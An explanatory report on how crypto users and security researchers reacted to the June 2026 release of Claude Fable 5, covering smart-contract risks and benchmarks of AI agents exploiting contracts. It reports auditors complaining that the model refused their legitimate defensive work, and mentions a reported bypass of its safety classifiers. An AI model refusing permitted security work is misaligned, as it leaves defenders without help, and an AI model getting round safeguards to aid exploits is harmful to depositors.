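# How security professionals and crypto users responded to the public release of Claude Fable 5

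## What did Anthropic release, and why did it concern people who hold crypto?

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the first publicly available model in what Anthropic calls its Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models. Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic put filters on Fable 5 to stop the public from using that ability.

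The release still worried some people who hold cryptocurrency. Much of their money is held in programs that anyone can read and that often nobody can fix, so a cheap way to find flaws threatens them more directly than most computer users. Security researchers complained instead that the filters also blocked defensive work. On 12 June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, and access returned on 1 July.

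### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word).

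Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because its ability to find software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. In the weeks before the announcement, the company had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

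On 22 May, Anthropic published its first totals in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), as two counts that do not overlap. The roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also run the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 of those high or critical.

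The partners' figure is hard to check from outside because Anthropic followed normal practice and held back most details until fixes were in wide use. It did give examples. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and the network company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. For the open-source scan, Anthropic separated what the model reported from what people confirmed. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 of those to be of high or critical severity. If the same 62% held for the rest, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

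Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard has later figures. They cover flaws of every severity and several Claude models, so the two columns below do not measure the same thing.

| Step, open-source projects only | 22 May, rated high or critical | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models reported | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| People checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| People confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
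| Maintainers received | 530 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "real" loosely enough to include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November, 3,225 were sent without a check by an outside firm. The severity ratings are even less reliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

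The day before Fable 5 came out, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not document. Anthropic said there were few patches because people could not keep up with the models' reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports down. Later numbers fit that explanation reasonably well, since by November reviewers had got through only about a sixth of what the models had reported. Mythos Preview does seem to find many real flaws, though many are less serious than its own ratings suggest, and they are found much faster than they are fixed.

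### One model under two sets of safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said in the same post that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the timing was due to greater confidence in the guardrails (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

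Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but they differ in their safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead (the "fallback"), and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 runs with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted, and at launch only Glasswing partners could use it that way.

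Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Because that average covers every kind of user, it is a poor measure of how well the model served security professionals. Someone who reviews code for security flaws could trigger the fallback far more often than someone who drafts contracts or builds websites.

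For both models, Anthropic charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. That was twice the price of Opus 4.8 but only 40% of what Mythos Preview cost. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in most paid subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, but the model's withdrawal on 12 June ended that period early. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests and to study harmless requests that the classifiers had flagged by mistake.

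Anthropic wrote that preventing every general-purpose bypass of the filters was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make bypasses slow and expensive enough to catch. In its 2 June post, it had predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without such safeguards. A person with money in a vulnerable program could fairly read these statements as a warning that thieves might get help from such a model within a year, even if Fable 5 itself refused.

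### How crypto keeps money in code

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, with no central operator. Some blockchains, most prominently Ethereum, store not only balances but also programs called smart contracts, which hold and move funds by fixed rules. Developers combine smart contracts into DeFi (decentralised finance) protocols, which offer services such as lending and trading without a bank or broker. In a lending protocol, for example, the contract takes deposits, pays out loans against collateral and controls who can withdraw what. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) put the value in DeFi protocols at $138 billion and the amount lost to hacks at $9 billion.

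Anyone can call a contract's public functions and can usually read its code. An attacker who spots an error in the code therefore doesn't need to steal a password or break into a company's network. One transaction that the code wrongly permits may be enough, and nobody can reverse it once the blockchain has recorded it.

Users can lose more than they have deposited. To swap one token for another on a decentralised exchange, a user first grants the exchange's contract a token approval, a standing permission to move that token out of the user's wallet. The *Trillion Dollar Security Project*, a review of Ethereum's weak points coordinated by the Ethereum Foundation, found that many wallets default to approvals with no spending limit or expiry date, and that most give users no way to check which approvals they have granted. An attacker who later compromises the contract can take approved tokens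 from the user's wallet, even if the user never deposited them anywhere. Cancelling an approval requires another transaction and a fee.

Most people reach a contract through a front end, a website or app that prepares transactions for them to sign. Because front ends are ordinary web software, an attacker can hijack the site's address or insert malicious script into the page, then steer users to a fraudulent contract while the real one keeps working normally. Attackers can also target administrators' keys, which may let whoever holds them change a protocol's settings or take its funds. Teams can guard against the loss of a single key with a multisig wallet, which requires several keyholders, say three out of five, to sign each transaction.

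Before launching a contract, a careful team pays a specialist firm for an audit, a review of its code for flaws. Auditors miss some flaws, and the Ethereum guide *Smart contract security* tells developers to treat an audit as one more round of review. It also recommends bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report a flaw instead of using it to steal money.

Flaws also spread because DeFi developers often start from a fork, a copy of an established protocol's code. Anyone who finds an error in one copy can look for it in the others. *DeFiScreener* (2026) describes a case from 20 July 2023, when attackers struck two projects on the BNB Chain blockchain, FFIST and Utopia. Both contracts used the same function to hand out free tokens, and it ran on every transfer. The function overwrote the chosen address's balance with one wei, the smallest unit, instead of adding to it. Either one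 project had copied the other or both had copied the same earlier code, and nobody had reviewed that part of it.

### Why a contract is harder to repair than a browser

Someone who finds a flaw in a browser normally tells the developer privately and, by convention, gives them 90 days to fix it before publishing. After the developer releases a fix, attackers can study it and target people who have not yet installed it. This period is called the patch gap, and the danger shrinks with every installation. Mozilla could deal with 271 Firefox flaws in a single version this way.

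Developers usually cannot change a smart contract's code after deploying it, even to fix a flaw, and victims seldom recover stolen funds. Some developers prepare for repairs by having users interact with a proxy, a contract that stores the balances and passes each call to a second contract containing the rules. To fix the rules, the developers deploy a new second contract and point the proxy at it, so users can keep using the same address.

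Few contracts work like this. Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, found that 14.2% of the 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022 were proxies. Of those proxies, 32.2% allowed upgrades, or between 4% and 5% of all contracts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found 3% in a set of 44 million. Neither study measured the share of funds held in upgradeable contracts, but it is probably higher, because Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that proxies are used more than other contracts.

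Upgrades also create a risk, because whoever controls the proxy can change the protocol's rules. A thief with the right keys could take everything in the protocol. Requiring several signatures makes that harder, but it also delays urgent repairs. Some contracts also have an emergency stop, which lets a designated party freeze certain functions. This can interrupt a theft, but it doesn't fix the flaw, and users have to trust that party.

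Browser users who hear about a flaw can install the update. But if nobody can alter or freeze a contract, a public warning shows attackers where to look, and users can only withdraw their deposits and cancel their approvals before an attack.

### Dates of the release and withdrawal

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. The dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reported the last two dates.

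- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: After learning of a reported bypass, the US government bars foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic cannot check nationality in real time and disables both for all customers.
- 30 June: The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5. It had approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June.
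- 1 July: Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5, with an additional classifier aimed at the reported bypass.

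## Why did crypto users urge one another to reduce their exposure?

People who posted warnings expected Fable 5 to make flaws in smart contracts cheap to find, so thieves would attack projects they had previously ignored. On 10 June, the crypto news site Cointelegraph reported that users were telling one another to review their exposure to DeFi protocols. Its main named source was the investor Simon Dedic, founder of Moonrock Capital. Dedic's argument about costs is largely sound, but it also applied to AI models that thieves could use before 9 June, so it depends much less on Fable 5 than the warnings implied.

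### Who gave the warnings

Dedic told users to review their wallet permissions, put less money in risky protocols and use hardware wallets, devices that keep a user's private keys offline. According to Islam in *Crypto News Today*, Dedic reasoned that attackers would need less skill and fewer resources to find flaws in unaudited protocols.

Other warnings extended beyond crypto. Protos' *Anthropic’s public Claude Fable release has crypto on edge* quoted Omer Demirel, chief executive of Floors Finance, who predicted "doomsday for the internet". Billy Luedtke, chief executive of Intuition, thought using almost anything online would be dangerous "for a bit", after which the internet and crypto would enter "a golden age of security". An analyst who posts as The DeFi Investor advised users to revoke all token approvals, use only heavily audited apps and spread funds across several wallets.

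According to Protos, the alarm began before the release, so Demirel and Luedtke were reacting to what Anthropic had published about its earlier Mythos model, not reporting what Fable 5 would do for a member of the public. They had some reason to worry. The day before the release, Anthropic's own security researchers had written that one person with a language model could turn a month of software patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Crypto users were also nervous because thieves had taken more than $600 million from DeFi in April alone.

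The press coverage makes the group look larger than it was. *Is Claude Fable 5 Crypto's Next Big Security Nightmare?*, on the news site Yellow, repeats the names from Protos and adds one, a market commentator called The Milk Road, who thought a serious hack was unlikely. Islam names only Dedic and Michael Egorov, the founder of Curve Finance, who thought careless handling of keys and software suppliers was more dangerous than contract flaws. BeInCrypto's *Claude Fable 5* attributes to the hacker MevenRekt nearly the same statement about cost and skill that Cointelegraph attributed to Dedic, and it is unclear who made it first. Across the five articles, five people gave warnings or protective advice and two played down the threat.

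These posts show that several people with businesses or investments in crypto were worried, and why, but not how common the worry was. None of the articles cites a poll or a count of posts, and reporters have an obvious reason to pick a line about doomsday over a post from someone who was not concerned. Protos wrote that "the crypto community" was getting antsy, but it quoted a handful of people, one of whom disagreed.

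### The argument about the cost of an attack

Dedic's main premise was that the cost and skill needed to find an exploitable flaw were about to fall almost to zero. A second, implied premise is that thieves have left many flawed contracts alone because searching them costs more than it is likely to bring in. If both are true, thieves should attack more contracts as searching becomes cheaper.

He expected unaudited protocols, forks and small projects to suffer. Nobody has checked unaudited protocols for easy mistakes. A fork may contain a flaw that is already public, so an attacker only has to adapt a known attack. Small projects hold too little money to justify an expensive search for flaws, but they may justify a cheap one.

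Suppose, for example, that an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in a contract and taking $200,000. The expected gain is $10,000, so a search that costs $50,000 loses money on average, while one that costs $500 makes $9,500. At the same odds, cutting the search cost from $50,000 to $500 lowers the amount a contract must hold for the attacker to break even from $1 million to $10,000.

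Searching real contracts for unknown flaws can cost even less, though it succeeds far less often. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested AI agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts on BNB Chain. None had a known flaw, and each token had at least $1,000 available for trading. The researchers used simulated copies of the blockchain, so they took no real money. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws, and its simulated attacks brought in $3,694.

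| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average cost per contract searched | $1.22 |
| Average cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average take per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

The agent succeeded on fewer than one contract in a thousand, and the exercise barely broke even. But it required no human skill beyond setting up the agent, and Xiao and colleagues expected costs to keep falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful attack had dropped by 70%. An attacker could also save money by skipping contracts unlikely to contain a flaw.

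The evidence for forks is stronger. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) rebuilt 541 past thefts and had AI agents try to repeat a sample of 200 on copies of the blockchain. The agents received the contract's address, the faulty function and the type of flaw, which is roughly what an attacker knows after finding a copy of code that someone has already exploited. The agent using GPT-5.5 took on average about 44% of what the real thief had taken, at $2.39 per case. With the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it took 37% at $0.37 per case. The models may have seen descriptions of some of these thefts in training.

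Huang and colleagues' data weaken the assumption that thieves had been ignoring small projects. The median theft in their collection was $49,000, though a few enormous ones raised the average to $2.1 million. Most of the thefts below the median presumably looked worthwhile to the attackers at the time, so the $50,000 search in the example is too expensive to describe many real attacks. Cheap AI searches would expand an existing trade in small thefts.

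### Who would search first?

Cheaper searches also help a project's own developers. In the example above, a project holds $200,000 and faces a 5% chance of losing it all. A review would save it $10,000 on average, so it should pay $500 for one but not $50,000. Small projects that could never justify an audit would gain the most, and Dedic thought these same projects would become targets.

Before launch, developers have the advantage because they can check the code while nobody else can see it, and they can fix a flaw by editing a file. Xiao and colleagues designed their test system so that developers could run it on a contract before deploying it.

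After a contract launches, an attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it immediately, while developers must write a fix that does not break anything else, and they usually cannot install it. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of their 541 cases, because the other contracts could not be changed or lacked the necessary data. In 23% of those 94 cases, GPT-5.5 produced a repair that blocked the original attack and still let ordinary transactions through.

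Some projects have nobody left to check their code. Xiao and colleagues got no answer from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other. An independent hacker rescued the money in the first contract. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the second, a thief found it too and took about $1,000.

Outsiders who look for flaws on a project's behalf may also earn too little. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimated that attackers using AI agents make a profit once a flaw is worth $6,000, while defenders need one worth $60,000. A tenfold gap would arise if, for instance, a project paid a reward of a tenth of the money at risk, since a thief keeps all of it.

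Dedic's warning therefore applies best to running contracts that nobody maintains or can change. It is less persuasive for new projects, whose developers can run the same cheap search before anyone deposits money.

### Would Fable 5 do the searching?

Those who issued the warnings of 9 and 10 June also assumed that a thief could get Fable 5 to search contracts for flaws despite its filters. BeInCrypto argued that contracts fell into a grey zone because looking for a flaw in one resembles ordinary coding more than a conventional cyberattack, but it did not report a test. A few days later, a CoinDesk article that MEXC reposted as *Crypto’s next billion-dollar hacker may move at superhuman speed* (2026) suggested instead that the filters might be designed to catch obvious requests about smart contracts. Auditors soon complained that Fable 5 was refusing their work, which supports CoinDesk's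 guess, at least for people who openly stated what they wanted.

A thief would be less open about their intentions. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, told CoinDesk that guardrails "raise friction" but are not reliable against a determined adversary. Within three days of the release, the government had learned of a reported bypass. Fable 5 might therefore have helped some attackers, but they would have needed more effort and faced a greater risk of detection than "effectively zero" cost and skill implies.

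Attackers could also use GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did well in Huang and colleagues' tests and do not run behind Anthropic's filters. Fable 5 is probably better at finding difficult flaws, but an attacker looking for copied mistakes in small projects had little need for it. Anyone with money in a weak contract had good reason to move it before 9 June, and still did despite Anthropic's filters.

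### What each piece of advice protects against

Revoking approvals protects tokens that are still in a user's wallet. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) explains the attack that revoking guards against, and a hypothetical case shows how much a user can lose through an unlimited approval.

Alice has 5,000 USDC, a token worth one dollar, and wants to swap 100 of them on an exchange. Her wallet suggests an unlimited approval, and she signs it. The exchange's contract takes 100 USDC but keeps its permission to take more. A year later, Alice has 24,900 USDC in the same wallet. A thief then discovers that a carelessly written function in the exchange's contract lets anyone make the contract send instructions to other contracts, and uses it to order a transfer of all 24,900 USDC from Alice's wallet. The USDC contract checks whether the exchange has permission and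 whether Alice has enough money. Both checks pass, so the transfer goes through, even though Alice signed nothing that day and had no money on the exchange.

The thief can take the remaining approval or the balance, whichever is smaller. If Alice had approved only 100 USDC, the original swap would have used up the approval and the thief would have got nothing from her. She could also have reduced the approval to zero by revoking it at any time before the theft, even if the exchange had shut down, because the token's own contract keeps the record of approvals.

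Ruaro and colleagues looked for this kind of flaw in 424,676 Ethereum contracts that had received approvals. They flagged 32,582 as possibly vulnerable and built working attacks against 410, which put about $3.4 million at risk. They counted $65 million in thefts of this type since 2020. Revoke.cash's *Approval Hacks & Exploits* gives a total of more than $356 million, but includes cases where attackers stole administrators' keys or set up fake websites. Revoke.cash sells a service for managing approvals, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, though it describes each incident separately.

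Two of those incidents show the danger of old approvals. In January 2026, a thief took about $13.4 million from people who had approved SwapNet, a trading service built into the Matcha Meta app. The victims had turned off Matcha's default setting, which limited each approval to one trade. In July, an attacker cheaply bought control of BarnBridge, a protocol that had shut down in 2023, and took about $777,000 from wallets that still had approvals for it. A former BarnBridge user who had followed The DeFi Investor's advice in June would have lost nothing.

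Revoking approvals does not protect money that a user has already deposited in a protocol, or stop the user from signing a harmful approval later. In April 2026, attackers took over the web address of the exchange CoW Swap and sent visitors to a fake site, where they stole about $1.2 million by getting people to sign new approvals and other permissions. A user who had revoked every approval that morning could still have lost money. Users also cannot keep every approval revoked and continue to use DeFi, because apps always need some allowance, as MetaMask's *How to revoke smart contract allowances/token approvals* explains.

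Acting in a hurry is also risky. Revoke.cash warns that fake copies of its site appear within hours of any DeFi exploit, when frightened users are searching for it. The real site was itself affected in December 2023, when attackers put wallet-draining code into a software library used by Revoke.cash and many other crypto websites. Some users also think they have revoked an approval when they have only disconnected their wallet from an app. According to Trezor's *Revoke smart contracts and allowances*, disconnecting stops the app from seeing the wallet's address and balances, but the app can still move tokens until the user revokes the approval.

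Withdrawing from a protocol protects a user's deposits, because a thief can no longer take them through a flaw in the contract or by stealing the keys that control it. The second kind of attack can cause large losses. In October 2024, hackers linked to North Korea tricked developers at the lending protocol Radiant Capital into signing away control of its lending pools and stole about $60 million. Their code then began taking tokens from wallets that had given Radiant approval to move them. Someone who had withdrawn from Radiant but left an approval in place was still exposed, so a user who leaves a protocol needs to revoke its approvals as well as withdraw.

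Users who withdraw also give up the interest or service that attracted them. That is probably worthwhile for an unaudited or abandoned protocol, but the case for leaving every protocol because of one model's release was much weaker.

**Moving funds to a new hardware wallet** mainly protects against malware that copies private keys from a computer or phone. Moving tokens to a new address also protects them from old approvals, because each approval applies to a particular address. But a user who loads an old recovery phrase (the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys) onto the new device keeps the old addresses and their approvals.

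A hardware wallet cannot fix a flawed contract, and if its owner signs a harmful approval, the signature is still valid. Guillemet recommended devices with a trusted screen that shows users what they are about to sign. His company sells these devices, which do help against fake websites.

The device itself can also be insecure. On 30 July 2026, owners of Coldcard, a hardware wallet for Bitcoin, discovered that thieves had been emptying their wallets. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, traced the problem to a 2021 code change that made recovery phrases far too predictable. A phrase should have 128 bits of randomness, which makes it practically impossible to guess. One affected model provided only about 40 bits, or roughly a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that by 3 August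 thieves had taken about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses.

The thieves did not need to touch a device. Installing the corrected software did not make an existing phrase safe, so owners had to move their money to a new wallet. Coldcard's maker, Coinkite, thought the attacker had probably used AI to review old versions of its public code, according to Decrypt's *Coldcard key exploit drains $38M*. Most of the June advice concerned Ethereum tokens, which Coldcard does not hold. But a bitcoin owner who followed that advice and set up a new Coldcard in the usual way would have moved savings into a wallet with a guessable key.

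Spreading funds across wallets limits how much one mistake can cost, but it does not make theft less likely. If someone keeps $10,000 in one wallet that has a 2% chance of being robbed, the expected loss is $200. If they divide the money equally among five wallets, each with an independent 2% risk, the expected loss is still $200. The chance of losing everything becomes tiny, but the chance of losing at least $2,000 rises from 2% to almost 10%. Most people would sensibly prefer to split the money, though they would then have five recovery phrases to protect.

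Splitting funds across wallets helps only if the wallets don't share the same risks. A thief who gets a recovery phrase can take the funds from every address derived from it, and one attack on a flawed protocol can drain the deposits of every wallet that uses it. It is more useful to keep most of the money at an address that never grants approvals and to use DeFi from another address with a small balance.

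**Using only heavily audited services** follows most directly from Dedic's argument. Auditors should catch many of the simple errors that a cheap search would find, and a well-funded project is more likely to have someone on hand when a problem appears. However, an audit covers only the code that existed when the auditors read it. In January 2024, an attacker took about $3.3 million from wallets that had approved Socket, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The attacker used a feature that Socket had added three days earlier, so an audit of the older code could not have found the flaw.

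A user may also depend on contracts that the audit of a well-known app did not include. Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief* noted that the attacker in the SwapNet theft never touched Matcha's core contracts. A contract audit does not cover how a company's staff protect their keys. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, a thief took more than $30 million from the identity service Humanity Protocol after obtaining three of its six private keys, which were all on one employee's laptop.

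## Does skill at finding flaws in browsers carry over to smart contracts?

The thief who robbed Humanity Protocol used stolen keys rather than a flaw in a contract. Michael Egorov, the founder of the decentralised exchange Curve Finance, expected stolen keys and compromised suppliers of front-end software to remain the main dangers, and he did not expect a wave of contract hacks. He argued that Mythos Preview had excelled on programs with millions of lines, while a smart contract has only a few thousand. In his view, people and ordinary AI models can already read all of a contract, so a stronger model has little left to find.

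Egorov was partly right. Mythos Preview leads other models on contracts, though by less than on browsers, and the length of the code explains less than he thought. He also had a commercial reason to play down the danger, since Curve depends on people leaving money in its contracts.

### Does Mythos Preview stand out because it can handle large programs?

Mythos Preview's best-documented advantage is in turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a clear gain in that skill. It was less certain how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice, partly because no remaining test of that skill is hard enough to separate the best models.

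*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two tests that outside researchers designed. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 now-fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives both the vulnerable version and the patch, which shows roughly where the flaw is. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run arbitrary code. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one succeeded twice with proprietary tools.

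ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects, and gives the model information about the flaw in each task. With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview completed 157 attacks through the intended flaw, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15.

V8 is a large program, but a model that has the patch can skip most of it. The hard part is combining several partial successes into a complete attack, such as corrupting memory and then escaping the walled-off area where V8 keeps a web page's data. Many attacks on contracts also take several steps, so this skill could be useful against programs of any length.

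Earlier review may affect how many flaws a model finds more than the size of the code does. The file-transfer program curl has 176,000 lines of code, far more than a typical contract, yet only one of the five findings Mythos reported in it proved to be a vulnerability. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on the blog daniel.haxx.se, reports that developers had written and rewritten each line 4.14 times on average and had published 188 security flaws. A heavily audited contract may resemble curl in having had so much review, which would support Egorov's argument. However, Firefox had also had years of review before Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version, so curl may be an exception.

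### Can short code behave in complicated ways?

A current model can easily take in a few thousand lines of contract code at once. To judge whether the code is safe, it also has to work out what happens when other contracts call it or prices move, and whether someone could profit from an unusual sequence of transactions. Much of the information needed to do this is outside the contract.

Suppose a 300-line contract lends up to half the value of a borrower's collateral and takes the collateral's price from a small exchange. Someone who deposits 1,000 tokens at $1 each can borrow $500. If the exchange's price briefly jumps to $10, the same tokens support a loan of $5,000, which the borrower has no reason to repay once the price falls back. The lending contract and the exchange have both done what their code specifies. The developers' mistake was to assume that the price would be reliable, and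 a reviewer who didn't also study the exchange could miss it.

Huang and colleagues attributed 23% of the 541 thefts in CyberChainBench to prices that an attacker could distort and 32% to faulty accounting. They estimated that 42% of the attacks took a single step, 47% took several, and 11% involved long chains across different protocols.

They also gave AI agents a contract's address and asked them to find the flaw without hints. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, correctly named both the function and the type of flaw in 37.5% of cases. It scored 43% on the easy cases and 28% on the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36% on thefts from before 2025 but only 21% on later ones, which were less likely to appear in its training data. The marking was strict, and agents often lost credit by confusing an accounting error with a price problem. But GPT-5.5 also identified the faulty function only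 about half the time, even though it could read the whole contract.

*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating length from complexity. The researchers redeployed 387 contracts with known flaws so that the main code sat behind extra contracts at other addresses, leaving the original logic unchanged and its source code public. Three AI agents correctly explained the flaw in 23.5% of cases before the change and 6.6% afterwards. The agents often found the right contract but still missed the flaw. The researchers were promoting this arrangement as a defence, so they had an interest in a large drop, but the amount of code alone doesn't easily explain the result.

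*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern in 22 thefts that occurred after mid-February 2026, too recently for the models to have seen them in training. In six cases, all or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaw, which was a clear mistake within one function. All eight missed the flaw in four other cases, and only one found it in another five. The difficult flaws typically involved several contracts or one protocol's trust in another.

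One of their older examples concerns Coinbase's smart wallet, which can have several owners. An owner could sign an instruction to remove another owner by position in a list, and the wallet accepted the same instruction on every blockchain. But the lists could differ between blockchains, so an instruction meant for one might remove the wrong person on another. Only one of 26 agent set-ups found this flaw. In another wallet project, Sequence, none of the 26 found either of two serious flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked one of the faulty features as secure.

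Systems that write attacks have trouble with the same kind of problem. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes one that failed in three cases, including one where it triggered an unfair exchange rate but could not find a way to profit from it across several contracts.

Ordinary models therefore still miss many flaws in short programs, and a better model could find more. But finding the missed flaws often requires understanding several protocols, and a new model's improvement at that is the hardest to predict.

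### How well can AI models attack contracts?

In a December 2025 study, Xiao and colleagues ran the first large test. They assembled SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025, and asked ten models to find each flaw and take the money on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Together, the models succeeded on 207 contracts with eight tries per model, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. The study also searched new contracts for unknown flaws.

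The models might have read about many of those thefts in training. On thefts from after their training data ended, they succeeded in 19 of 34 cases, for a total of $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding in 13 of the 20 cases it could not have seen. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the number of successes is a better measure of skill than the dollar total. Xiao and colleagues also found that the proceeds of an attack depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful link to the complexity of its code.

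In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which scores agents separately on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 flaws from 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting them, while GPT-5, a model about six months older, scored 33.3%. The best score for finding flaws was lower, at 45.6%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. That article gives slightly different launch figures of 120 flaws and a 72% exploit score. OpenAI noted that agents sometimes stopped after finding one problem instead of checking the rest of the code.

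EVMbench probably overstates what agents could do to a live protocol. The agents it tested worked on a clean local blockchain, sometimes with stand-ins for real contracts. OpenAI acknowledged that widely used contracts receive more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to exploit.

OpenZeppelin (2026) added that most of the audit reports were public before the models' training ended. It also judged that at least four of the flaws rated high severity could not be exploited. The company sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that AI tools need expert supervision, but its objections are specific enough to check. For example, one of the four flaws could be exploited only if a number wrapped around when it fell below zero, which the contract's version of the programming language prevents by default.

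Peng and colleagues tried to repeat EVMbench's result on their set of 22 recent thefts. One of the three researchers works for BlockSec, another company that sells audits. The team gave five agents up to six hours per theft and no hints. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent in a separate test of finding flaws had identified 65% of them. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan.

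Two months later, Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result with Mythos Preview. They tested it on an updated version of SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from 2026, all of which happened after the models' training data ended. It succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 succeeded against the protocol Truebit, and only Mythos Preview succeeded against Makina.

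Test design partly explains the difference between none of 110 and all 12. Cheng and colleagues counted the best of eight tries. In the original SCONE-bench, agents also received the contract's source code, a summary of its balances and a million units of the blockchain's currency to spend. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather the information and arrange the tokens for the attack themselves. Since the second-best model in Cheng and colleagues' test took about $20 million, easier conditions probably explain much of the gap, and Mythos Preview's greater skill explains some of the rest.

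Cheng and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between browsers and contracts.

| Target | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine | Ran its own code in 21 | None did under the same conditions |
| 898 flaws in V8, Linux and other software | Completed 157 attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15 |
| 12 smart contracts | Took $35 million in simulation | Next-best model took about $20 million |

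Skill at attacking browsers seems to carry over to smart contracts, since the same model led on every target. Its lead was smaller on contracts because other models could already do much of the work of attacking them. That supports Egorov's view that a Mythos-class model would change less for contracts than for browsers. But this should not reassure depositors much, because thieves could use those other models too.

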